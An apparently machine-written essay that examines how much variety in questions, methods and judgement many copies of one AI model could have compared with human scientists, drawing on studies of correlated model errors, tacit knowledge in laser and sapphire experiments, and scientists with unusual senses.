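# Where variety among scientists comes from, and how much of it copies of one AI model could have

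## In what ways do scientists differ that copies of one AI model do not?

Scientists who study the same subject differ in their bodies, their skills, the laboratories and instruments they can use, the discipline that trained them and the lives they have led. "Variety" here means the resulting differences in what they ask, notice, do and conclude. This now matters in practice for AI because developers run many copies of a single model as researchers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that many instances of Claude working autonomously might compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. All those instances would start from the same trained network.

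Suppose ten scientists study why an antibiotic that kills nearly all of a bacterial colony leaves a few cells alive. One trained as a physicist and treats survival as a matter of chance. Another has a microscope that can follow single cells for days, and so studies individual cells rather than the averages colleagues use. A third spent years on a hospital ward and wants to know why the infection came back in patients who took every dose. A fourth has grown this species for two decades and can tell at a glance when something is wrong with a culture. If ten copies of one AI model worked on the same problem with the same instructions and tools, their answers would differ in wording and order, and occasionally in substance. But all ten copies learned from the same text, and the explanation that is most probable for one is most probable for the rest.

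*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment in which teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. Each copy had its own workspace, and the copies shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. A server scored every method from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as a strong model trained on correct answers). One team got no separate directions. In the other, each copy got a different starting point, kept short and deliberately vague, such as trying tools for inspecting a model's internals or reweighting the training data. The undirected copies soon converged on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed copies continued to explore a wider range of approaches, improved faster and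 finished with higher scores.

This compares only one team with one other, and since the copies could read each other's findings, some of the crowding may come from the forum rather than from their shared weights. However, the directed team used the same forum and stayed varied. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter on AI research, adds the most important caveat here, which is that people created some of that diversity by sending the copies in different directions.

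### What training fixes, and what it leaves open

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The weights are the numbers in that formula, often many billions of them, and they are set by training. A program feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make the correct prediction more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Further rounds favour the kinds of answer that human raters or automatic checks score highly, and the developer then stores the weights in a file. In a 2024 remark reprinted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic's Jason Clinton described one such file, which tens of thousands of identical servers loaded and never changed. A copy is one running instance of such a file, and shared training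 is the training that all copies have in common.

So besides storing facts, the weights determine which explanation is likely to follow a given description, which analogy is unlikely and which will almost never appear. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that predicting the next word favours common patterns and smooths over outliers. They contrast this with human diversity, which grew out of people with different backgrounds, languages and values living side by side.

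Copies of one model can still differ in what they write. Random sampling is the least important reason. The program picks each next word at random, weighted by its probability, so ten copies given the same text will produce ten different continuations. But all ten copies draw from the same set of probabilities, whereas each scientist would bring a different set. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely words turn up more often. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) reviews research finding that this adds more incoherence than novelty.

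Instructions can make copies differ more, because they change the text on which all the probabilities depend. Claude's constitution, written by Anthropic, lets businesses give Claude their own instructions, information or a persona (a description of someone for the model to answer as), and it also covers cases where one instance of Claude directs others. But because many people send Claude similar messages, the constitution describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", and a policy is meant to give the same result whichever copy applies it.

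Tools and memory can give one copy information that the others lack. If a copy runs an experiment and keeps notes on it, its next answer depends on a result the other copies don't have. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual AI mind, points out that simultaneous instances of one persona can hold contradictory beliefs while sharing a temperament and skills. Separate memories would therefore change a copy's beliefs more easily than the way it tends to reason.

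Later training changes the weights, so a copy that is trained further on its own is strictly no longer a copy. It still keeps everything from the shared training that the later training does not overwrite.

### Where variety shows, and why it is not ability

Scientists can differ in the question they choose, the observation they make, the method they use and the interpretation they give. The doctor in the example above differs from the others in the question, and the owner of the microscope in the observation. The physicist differs in method, and perhaps also in interpretation, since someone who expects chance sees noise in a few surviving cells where someone else sees a hidden subpopulation. The distinction matters because an experiment usually leaves only some of these four free to vary. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the researchers chose the question and a server supplied the decisive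 observation, a score. The variety that collapsed was in method.

Variety is separate from ability. The nine undirected copies had the same weights as the nine directed ones, so they were equally able. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the undirected copies' final score was almost three times the 0.23 that two human researchers reached in seven days of tuning known methods, while the directed team reached 0.97. A group can be very able without much variety, and ten people guessing at random would have plenty of variety but no ability. Some differences are also not worth having. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context, since a set of texts can use a wide vocabulary and still convey one idea.

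### How many independent judgements do ten copies make?

Agreement among ten scientists is evidence to the extent that their mistakes are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits a standard way of measuring this to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling.

Take n judges who estimate the same thing. Each judge's error has variance σ². The errors of any two judges have correlation r, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no hint of another's and 1 if the two always err together. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

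(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m fully independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judgements:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, ten judges count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent judges. A thousand count as 1000/300.7, or about 3.3. Adding more judges never raises the number above 1/r.

| Correlation r | 10 judges count as | 1,000 judges count as | Upper limit, 1/r |
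|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to calculate how many judges are needed for a given amount of independent evidence. At r = 0.3, it takes 21 judges to match three independent ones, and no number can match four. The paper is about human raters, but the same arithmetic applies to any judges. Scientists who read the same journals and studied under the same professors also have an r above zero, so the question is how large it is.

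The closest test of copies that differ only by random sampling is in Zhang and Martinez (2025), *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They had seven openly available models judge, ten times per item, whether a proposed answer to a reasoning problem agreed with the reference answer. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The models were small, and a yes-or-no verdict leaves little room to differ. Some of the correlation also comes from hard items, which separate people would misjudge too.

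Differences in later training add some variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares several kinds of AI judges, including two that differ only in the random seed used in training. The errors of those two correlate at 0.36 to 0.39, while the errors of different models correlate at 0.24 on average. By the formula, ten judges as correlated as those two would count as a little over two independent judges.

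Even models from separate companies share many errors. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. Difficulty explained little of the correlation, because it fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. This lack of variety makes a group less accurate even when its members' ability stays the same. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, while nine judges with the same individual error patterns who erred independently would have been right about 94% of the time.

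Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left Kohli's figure almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. This is limited evidence against varied instructions, because all nine models got the same new wording each time. The study did not tell each model to take a different direction, as Wen and colleagues did with their copies.

Shared errors are especially harmful when one model checks another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A copy reviewing another copy's paper is an extreme case of a model judging a similar model.

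The effective number measures shared error, not the variety of ideas. A thousand copies with r = 0.3 make a poor jury, but they could still be useful for finding new ideas, since only one of them needs to hit on the right idea, provided there is some way to recognise it. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for weak judgement about which are promising, at least where experiments are cheap. To measure the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues used entropy. They had Claude sort each proposal into one of eleven families of method, then computed how evenly the copies were spread over the families at each step. If all nine copies work in one family, the entropy is 0 bits, and if each works in a different family, it is about 3.2 bits. The measure is coarse because two quite different ideas can fall in one family, and it depends on Claude's sorting. But it can show a loss of variety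 even when every idea is good, which no measure of error would show.

### Six human sources and four questions

Human variety has many origins, and six of them have a substantial literature: skills that people use but cannot put into words, known as tacit knowledge; bodies and senses; the local conditions of laboratories; instruments and the data they make available; training in a particular discipline; and life history and social position. They work by different mechanisms, so there is no reason to expect one answer for all of them about what copies could have. Four questions can be put to each:

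- Is it already in the written record, and so within reach of the shared training?
- If not, could someone record it?
- Could a copy acquire it by its own work, with its own tools and data?
- Would the difference survive pooling, that is, giving every copy what any one copy has learned?

Some of what distinguishes the scientists with the antibiotic problem would be easier for copies to acquire than the rest. Every copy already knows the physicist's way of treating survival as chance, because it is in textbooks, though a copy may need an instruction to use it. The doctor's observation about returning infections may never have been published, but a careful interviewer could write it down. Any copy that controls a suitable microscope could film single cells. It is less clear whether a copy could learn to notice when a culture is off. The scientist who can do this may be unable to say what the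 sign is, and a copy would need years of experience with cultures, or a very good camera and a record of how each culture turned out. Sharing any of these findings with every copy would add to what the group knows, but it would also remove a difference between its members.

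## Can skills that scientists cannot put into words reach an AI model?

A scientist who can see at a glance that something is wrong with a culture has what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. Tacit knowledge includes both knowledge that people have not put into words and knowledge that they cannot. For instance, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but cannot say how.

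Tacit knowledge affects scientists' conclusions as well as their manual skills. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, recalls that Robert Millikan threw out many runs without giving substantive reasons when he measured the charge on the electron. The runs he kept gave a value much closer to the modern one than the full set would have. But tacit judgment can also mislead. After the first announcement of cold fusion, many laboratories reported reproducing it, and most eventually withdrew the claim.

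The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), gave a reason to think that some knowledge must always remain unstated. He distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and argued that know-how cannot consist entirely of rules. A person can apply a rule well or badly. If applying it well required a second rule, applying the second would require a third, and so on without end. At some point people must be able to act without another rule. But someone could still describe any particular skill, as long as the reader already had the other skills needed to use the description.

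### A laser and a crystal

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how laboratories learned to build a new gas laser. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser works at ordinary air pressure, where electricity tends to jump through a gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. The design prevents this with pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique came from.

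Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded did so after visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Every laboratory that passed the technique on had a working laser of its own. Collins heard of two attempts to learn the technique from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

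Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe one thing that scientists learned through contact with a successful group. The laser needs a capacitor, a device that stores charge, about the size of a car battery. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't give the lengths of wires. Someone working from it would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench and run a wire up to the top electrode, and that wire was too long. A long wire resists sudden changes in current (a property called inductance), which stops a laser that depends on very short pulses from working. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its arrangement, mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, and they could do this without understanding inductance.

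Builders could also learn through contact what did not matter. One source laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed to shape from rough templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

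Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist told Collins about always giving "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Many early articles did little more than claim priority. A later one included scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build from it, but began by telephoning the authors about the tolerances. So the study is good evidence that the published papers left out what builders needed, but weaker evidence that no paper could have supplied it.

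Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a case less open to this doubt, because the people with the skill worked side by side with the people who wanted it. Q, the quality factor, measures how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. If an object vibrates f times a second, and the vibration takes τ seconds to shrink to about 37% of its original size, then

Q = π × f × τ

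Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, because it adds less noise at the frequencies the detectors measure. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. According to Collins (2000), in a working paper of the same title, nobody elsewhere had measured a Q above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian results. The crystals rang at around 40,000 vibrations a second, so by the formula, the highest Russian figure means that the ringing took about 53 minutes to shrink to 37% of its initial size, while the best Western figure means that it took under seven minutes.

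To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to track how the ringing fades. Almost every mistake makes the measured value too low, because it lets energy leak out through the thread, its clamp or the remaining air.

In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Moscow team then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the Glasgow group came to trust the Russians after seeing how carefully they worked. The group spent three weeks on a crystal that the visitor had left behind, tried 20 ways of hanging it and never got a Q above about 20 million. They then learned from Moscow that this crystal was not as good as the visitor had thought, but they still believed the Russian results.

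The visitor came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American-grown crystal, with no Russian present.

By then the group had learned several things from watching, most importantly patience. They used to accept a value once several runs agreed, while the visitor went on for days, changing one small thing after another. The visitor also saved time by pumping out less air for trial runs, and hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, so the thread was less likely to vibrate with it. Fine silk replaced the group's steel piano wire. The thread needed a trace of grease, either lard or skin grease, which the visitor applied by drawing the thread across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear. Only some people's skin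 was suitable.

The Russians' own book already mentioned a fatty film on the thread, and one of its diagrams showed a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the diagram as schematic. The expert does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. Collins calls this mismatched salience. The right amount of grease cannot be put into words, so someone has to point and say "like that", which Collins calls ostensive knowledge. In other cases an expert has a habit that matters and a visitor picks it up, without either of them realising.

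In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian result by itself, with tungsten wire, so contact wasn't the only route. Collins also proposes that papers could partly substitute for contact by reporting how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now. This would keep readers from giving up after a week on something that took others months.

In both cases the skill affected what scientists believed, which is why it counts as a source of variety. Until the visits of 1998, physicists in Moscow were sure that sapphire could reach a very high Q, while some in the West, who had measured only much lower values, doubted it. Ten copies of a model that had learned only from the published literature would all have started with the same information as the Western laboratories.

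### Relational, somatic and collective

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), which Taber's article reviews, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it is unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken only because of how people happen to deal with each other. They keep a secret, don't realise that someone needs to be told, or have not yet worked out what matters. The laser's short wire is an example. Once somebody writes such knowledge down, a model can learn it in training, and every copy then has it. Taber objects that this knowledge isn't tacit, since one person knows it explicitly and the other is just ignorant of it. The objection works for trade secrets but less well for the wire, because some people with working lasers did not know why theirs worked. Collins and Thorne add that research keeps producing new knowledge of this kind while the old is being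 explained. A model that relied on the literature would therefore always be somewhat behind, but so would any laboratory outside the circle of people who talk to each other.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. People can walk or ride a bicycle without being able to describe what their muscles are doing. A model has no muscles, but it may not need this knowledge in the human form. For example, a machine that applies grease could weigh it, where a person would judge the amount by feel. The more immediate question is whether a model can use words to help a person learn a bodily skill.

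Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Participants had eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to complete a set of biology tasks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

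Tests without bench work gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models were therefore much better at answering questions about laboratory work than at getting beginners to do it. The idea of somatic knowledge predicts this gap, but the trial cannot show that somatic knowledge is the cause. Beginners may have asked the wrong questions or needed more than eight weeks, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The models are also well over a year old.

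A model that can watch a beginner work does not need the beginner to describe the problem. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system built by a team at Stanford and Princeton. A camera in the wearer's safety goggles follows their hands, and the display flashes a warning if they reach for the wrong tube. This is a crude form of what the visitor from Moscow did in Glasgow. If such systems also record how each experiment turned out, they could give models examples of knowledge that people can show but cannot put into words.

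Of the kinds of tacit knowledge, Collins thinks a machine is least likely to acquire the collective kind. A salute is the same movement every time, but a greeting that suits one colleague may seem like a joke or an insult to another. Collins holds that knowing which greeting suits whom belongs to the society and not to any individual, and that people acquire this knowledge only by living in that society. Taber doubts this, arguing that if people can detect the cues they use to decide how to behave, someone could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine.

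Collective knowledge makes the members of a specialty alike, because they learn from each other what is worth reading and what is not worth trying. But it creates variety between specialties and between groups that rarely meet.

### Is the argument from text sound?

A common argument that models lack tacit knowledge goes like this:

1. Language models learn from text.
2. Tacit knowledge is not in text.
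3. So language models lack tacit knowledge.

The first premise is roughly true of most of what goes into a model's weights, but models also learn from images, people's ratings and automatic checks on their answers. Collins and Thorne accept that models may soon learn from speech too. They doubt that this would be enough, because scientists learn from small groups of experts who control who joins the conversation. A model that took in all recorded speech would be more like someone who reads everything on social media.

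The second premise conflates two claims: that no text states the knowledge, and that nobody could recover it from text. English grammar shows the difference. Native speakers follow many rules that they cannot state, and Collins used this in 2001 as the main example of knowledge that people can pass on "only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation". Language models have since learned to write fluent English from text that uses the rules without stating them.

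The economist David Autor explains in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) how machines can learn skills that people cannot put into words. Programmers long found it hard to automate tasks that people do without knowing how, because they had no rules to write down. Machine learning offers a way round this problem, since a program can infer the pattern from many examples of the task done well. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that AI researchers, who once neglected tacit knowledge, now make machines learn from examples even where people could simply have told them the rule. He calls this "Polanyi's revenge" and objects that the resulting systems are hard to understand and instruct, but he takes for granted that machines can acquire tacit knowledge.

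An AI model can learn an unstated skill from examples only if the examples contain some trace of it. Every English sentence bears traces of English grammar, but an article about a laser may contain no trace of how long a wire was, and then no amount of learning will recover the length. So the second premise is most useful as a claim about what scientists leave out of the record.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make that claim in detail in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, using the example of the search for solid materials that can carry the current inside a battery. Papers report the material that worked, but rarely that a standard recipe keeps producing unwanted by-products, that an impressive measurement came from the shape of the sample, or that several groups tried a family of materials and dropped it. A model trained on the papers therefore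 learns the conclusions without most of the reasons for them. Bisht and colleagues argue that training on more papers cannot fix this, because every paper has been filtered in the same way.

However, one of their own examples suggests that the gap is in the records, not in what models can learn. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on attempts to make new compounds, including unpublished failures. The model then did better than experienced chemists at picking conditions for making further compounds. Much of the chemists' judgement was presumably tacit, and the model did without it by learning from the kind of results that produce such judgement. Bisht and colleagues recommend collecting more material of this sort, including videos of laboratory work with comments by experienced researchers. They admit that these would be expensive to make and hard to standardise.

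Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would need a third, that models have no other way to learn. The Australian physicists learned by working at the problem themselves, and a copy with its own experiment could do the same. If its weights never changed and it kept only written notes, the next day it would have only what it had been able to put into words. But if further training on its experiments changed its weights, its skill could pass to any number of other copies as a file. The Glasgow group needed three visits over two summers to learn what the Moscow group knew. Copies could share a skill without such visits, but they would then no longer differ from one another.

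### Judgement without practice

Another of Collins's ideas, interactional expertise, fits awkwardly with the argument from text. It is the ability to talk and judge as a field's experts do without being able to do their work. People acquire it through long immersion in the experts' conversation. The best-known example is Collins himself, who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists without being one. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) mentions that he has twice passed an imitation game, a test in which judges question a real member of a group and someone pretending to be one.

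If a sociologist can learn a field's judgement from talk alone, hands-on practice isn't necessary, and a model's lack of a body is no obstacle. The remaining obstacle is the difference between what experts say to each other and what they write. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining a group of physicists and learning from their talk, as Collins did. But they think it would still lack what Collins himself lacks, an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before entering the specialty.

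Collins and Thorne's main evidence for the importance of talk is a study in which Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard type of detector. The physicists thought it was professionally written but decided not to read further. Their reasons included never having heard of the journal or the author, the author's thin record, a small circle of people citing each other, and a resemblance to old attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly through conversation in small groups.

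But much of that list is in the written record. A model with a search engine could check the journal, the author's record and the pattern of citations, and the style is in the paper itself. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text. They reply that a statistical test of what is normal would reject every radical idea, while physicists know when to make an exception. For example, physicists gave a hearing to Joe Weber's claim that one type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had thought, because Weber had earned their respect. This is a real difference if models can't make such exceptions, but the study of the physicists did not test any models.

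Collins and colleagues tested a panel of language models by asking whether existing detectors could pick up a "breathing" gravitational wave, which would stretch space equally in all directions across its path. The detectors compare the lengths of two arms at right angles, so a wave that changes both equally may leave no difference to measure. Most of the answers were bland descriptions of how the detectors work. Some contained proposals that nobody who had worked with a detector would make, because a detector several kilometres long can't be turned to face the source, and nobody knows in advance when a wave will come or from where.

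They also told the panel that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked for an article announcing the detection. Only one or two of the models' responses mentioned that a neutron star cannot have more than about 2.5 solar masses. None mentioned that LIGO could not detect such a pair, because the frequency of its gravitational waves would be too low.

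These failures are poor evidence that models lack tacit knowledge, because everything needed to avoid them is in print. Textbooks give the limit on neutron stars. They also give the rule that two such bodies stop circling each other at a frequency of roughly 4,400 vibrations a second divided by their combined mass in solar masses. Here that gives about 4 vibrations a second, and LIGO can detect very little below 10. The training data probably included these facts, and the models failed to use them. The prompt also presented the discovery as real and asked for a write-up, which encourages a model to comply. A physicist would more likely have objected, and the ability to sense that something is wrong before working out why may well be tacit. The models did much better on basic questions. Two physicists gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from November 2025, between 6 and 10 out of 10 on each of eleven questions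 about gravitational waves and a constant of atomic physics.

Collins and Thorne also looked for a question that nobody had yet written about. They adapted a well-known puzzle in which a game-show contestant has the best chance of winning a car, rather than a goat, by switching boxes. Their version is set after an apocalypse. In April 2025 they put it to 20 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All 20 recommended switching. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. But they had discarded four other human answers, two of them for lacking an explanation, so the difference between people and models is less clear than it looks. They expect later models to get the question right once people have discussed it in print, and would not count that as better reasoning. A fair test of newer models would therefore need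 a new unpublished puzzle each time.

In September 2026, days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, Collins proposed a different limit on AI in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries people could not, as long as the problem is closed, meaning that everyone already agrees on what the objects are and what counts as a result. Chess, mathematical problems and much of molecular biology are closed. Kepler's problem was open, because someone had to decide which observations to trust and what to look for in them before anyone could find a law of planetary motion. A 1980s program called BACON "rediscovered" Kepler's laws, but only from data that people had already cleaned to fit them. Collins argues that scientists settle open questions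 by developing new language together, so the intelligence is in the group. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that Einstein found new axioms by imagining physical sensations, where no written data existed for a model to learn from.

If new language comes from groups, it matters whether those groups have to consist of people. Collins's argument counts against a single model that reads what a community has written, but less clearly against many copies that run experiments together, argue about the results and need names for what they find. Wen and colleagues' teams of nine copies had a forum where this could have happened, but people had fixed the question and how answers would be scored in advance, which made the problem closed in Collins's terms.

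## What do bodies and senses contribute to discovery?

A scientist's body can contribute to a discovery in three ways. It is a sensor, so a chemist can smell a leaking solvent. It supplies concepts, as when physicists drew on the feeling of pushing and pulling for the idea of force. It is also present when something happens that no theory has a name for. A soil ecologist in a familiar forest may notice an odd smell that nobody had planned to measure. (Bodies also hold the manual skills that Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge, but people can use those for years without noticing anything new.)

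Sensors can be bought, and many concepts that began in bodily experience are now part of the language that every copy learned from. Being physically present is harder to replace. Bodies also differ, so if they matter to discovery, scientists with unusual senses should sometimes find what others miss. The best-known evidence for this comes from four scientists. In each case, the scientist's body might have supplied information that nobody else could have had, or it might only have helped the scientist find information that others could have found but didn't.

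### A biologist who reads shells by touch

Geerat Vermeij, who studies the evolution of shelled sea animals, has been blind since age three. In Scienceline's *Beyond the visible* (2019), Vermeij describes getting a quick sense of a shell's shape in the hand, exploring it with an index finger, then putting a needle into openings too narrow for a finger.

As a graduate student on Guam, Vermeij noticed that many shells on the reef were broken although they were thick and strong. In *To Sea With A Blind Scientist*, Vermeij (1989) recalls concluding that crabs and fishes had broken them, and suspecting that the knobs, spines and narrow openings of tropical shells were defences. Atlantic shells seemed to have less of this armour than shells from similar places in the western Pacific, a difference Vermeij (1976) described in *Nature*, in *Interoceanic differences in vulnerability of shelled prey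 to crab predation*. It then occurred to him that such armour had also been much rarer during the first 400 million years of snails' history. By 1977 he had developed these observations into the idea of a "Mesozoic marine revolution". According to *A bottom-up perspective on ecosystem change in Mesozoic oceans*, sea-floor animals changed widely and persistently between 252 and 66 million years ago, and Vermeij attributed this to growing pressure from shell-breaking predators.

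Touch can pick up fine differences between shells. After DNA had shown that clams classed as one species were two, the biologist David Hillis handed Vermeij six small ones without labels. In *Teaching Exploration*, Vermeij (2004) describes sorting them by feel, in a minute or two, into two groups of three that matched the DNA exactly. There are 31 ways to divide six shells into two groups, so a random guess would have been right about 3% of the time, or 10% if he had assumed equal groups. Luck is an unlikely explanation, though this was a single trial and Vermeij reported it himself.

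It is less clear that touch led to the theory. A sighted biologist can see that a shell is broken, and Vermeij doesn't credit touch for the observation when describing Guam. The theory may instead have come from Vermeij's habit of comparing places. At school in New Jersey, a teacher brought in shells from Florida, and Vermeij wondered why they were so much fancier than the ones from the Netherlands. Carmi Thompson, a museum curator quoted in Scienceline, suggests that blindness has a different advantage, because a fossil's colour often comes from minerals in the soil and can't mislead someone who can't see it. But a sighted palaeontologist or an AI copy can also decide to ignore colour.

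Vermeij also thinks that even blind people have to be taught to learn about objects with their fingers. Vermeij had assumed this came naturally until giving shells to a group of blind schoolchildren, most of whom felt them for a few seconds and put them down. Science Buddies' *STEM is for Everyone* reports Vermeij's view that blindness made for a better scientist. Blindness may have helped by forcing years of practice in careful observation.

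### Sound, blurred images and maize

Wanda Díaz-Merced lost her sight as a physics student and went on to study astronomical data by turning it into sound, a technique called sonification. A program assigns each measurement in a series a pitch or a loudness, so a repeating signal becomes a rhythm or a tone. In *Sonification of Astronomical Data* (2012), she and her colleagues reported picking out frequencies in X-ray observations of EX Hydrae, a pair of stars in which one pulls gas from the other.

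Nobody can see X-rays, so sighted astronomers need a machine to turn the measurements into a graph, just as Díaz-Merced needs one to turn them into sound. They all had the same information, but she examined it by ear. Sighted colleagues could have listened too, but they didn't need to because they had graphs. A copy could convert its data into any form, but it doesn't need to either. Unless someone tells it otherwise, it will probably choose the most common display in the literature.

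Matthew Schneps, an astrophysicist with dyslexia, looked for a visual advantage in other people with the condition. *The Advantages of Dyslexia* (Schneps, 2014) describes a test in which astrophysicists with dyslexia were better than their colleagues at spotting the simulated signature of a black hole in a noisy spectrum. *History of Reading Struggles Linked to Enhanced Learning in Low Spatial Frequency Scenes* (Schneps et al., 2012) compared college students with and without severe reading difficulties as they searched for a target in scenes that sometimes repeated. Students who learned a repeated scene would find its target faster. The two groups did equally well with arrangements of letter-like shapes and with ordinary photographs, but the students with reading difficulties learned more from blurred photographs.

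The samples in this research were small, and an advantage in one of three conditions could be due to chance. If the advantage is real, some people more readily notice a pattern that anyone could see. A program can search a spectrum for the same pattern, but only after someone has thought to look for it.

The fourth case is Barbara McClintock, who won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering that some genetic elements in maize move to new places on the chromosomes. Evelyn Fox Keller's biography of her, *A Feeling for the Organism*, came out the same year. McClintock told Keller that she knew every plant in her field, and that when she studied the chromosomes of a bread mould under a microscope, she felt as if she were down among them. Keller presented this closeness to the organism as a source of knowledge that other geneticists had undervalued.

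*The Tangled Field* (2001), by the historian Nathaniel Comfort, draws on McClintock's research notes and describes a less mystical scientist, who relied on careful crosses, exhaustive records and a practised eye. Comfort also disputes the story that geneticists ignored the discovery for decades. In Comfort's account, most who knew the work soon accepted that the elements moved, but doubted McClintock's larger theory that they control how an organism develops. That theory mattered more to McClintock, and later research did not support it in that form. So if a feeling for the organism guided the work, it did not help McClintock tell which of these ideas would last. Whichever biographer is right, other geneticists could examine the evidence in stained chromosomes and spotted kernels.

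### Do new categories need bodily contact?

None of these cases shows a body supplying information that no one else could have obtained. But a body might still make someone notice something that no existing category covers. Van Stan, Bach and colleagues argue in *Is Biology Necessary to Advance Biology?* that new categories in biology come from material contact with the living system under study.

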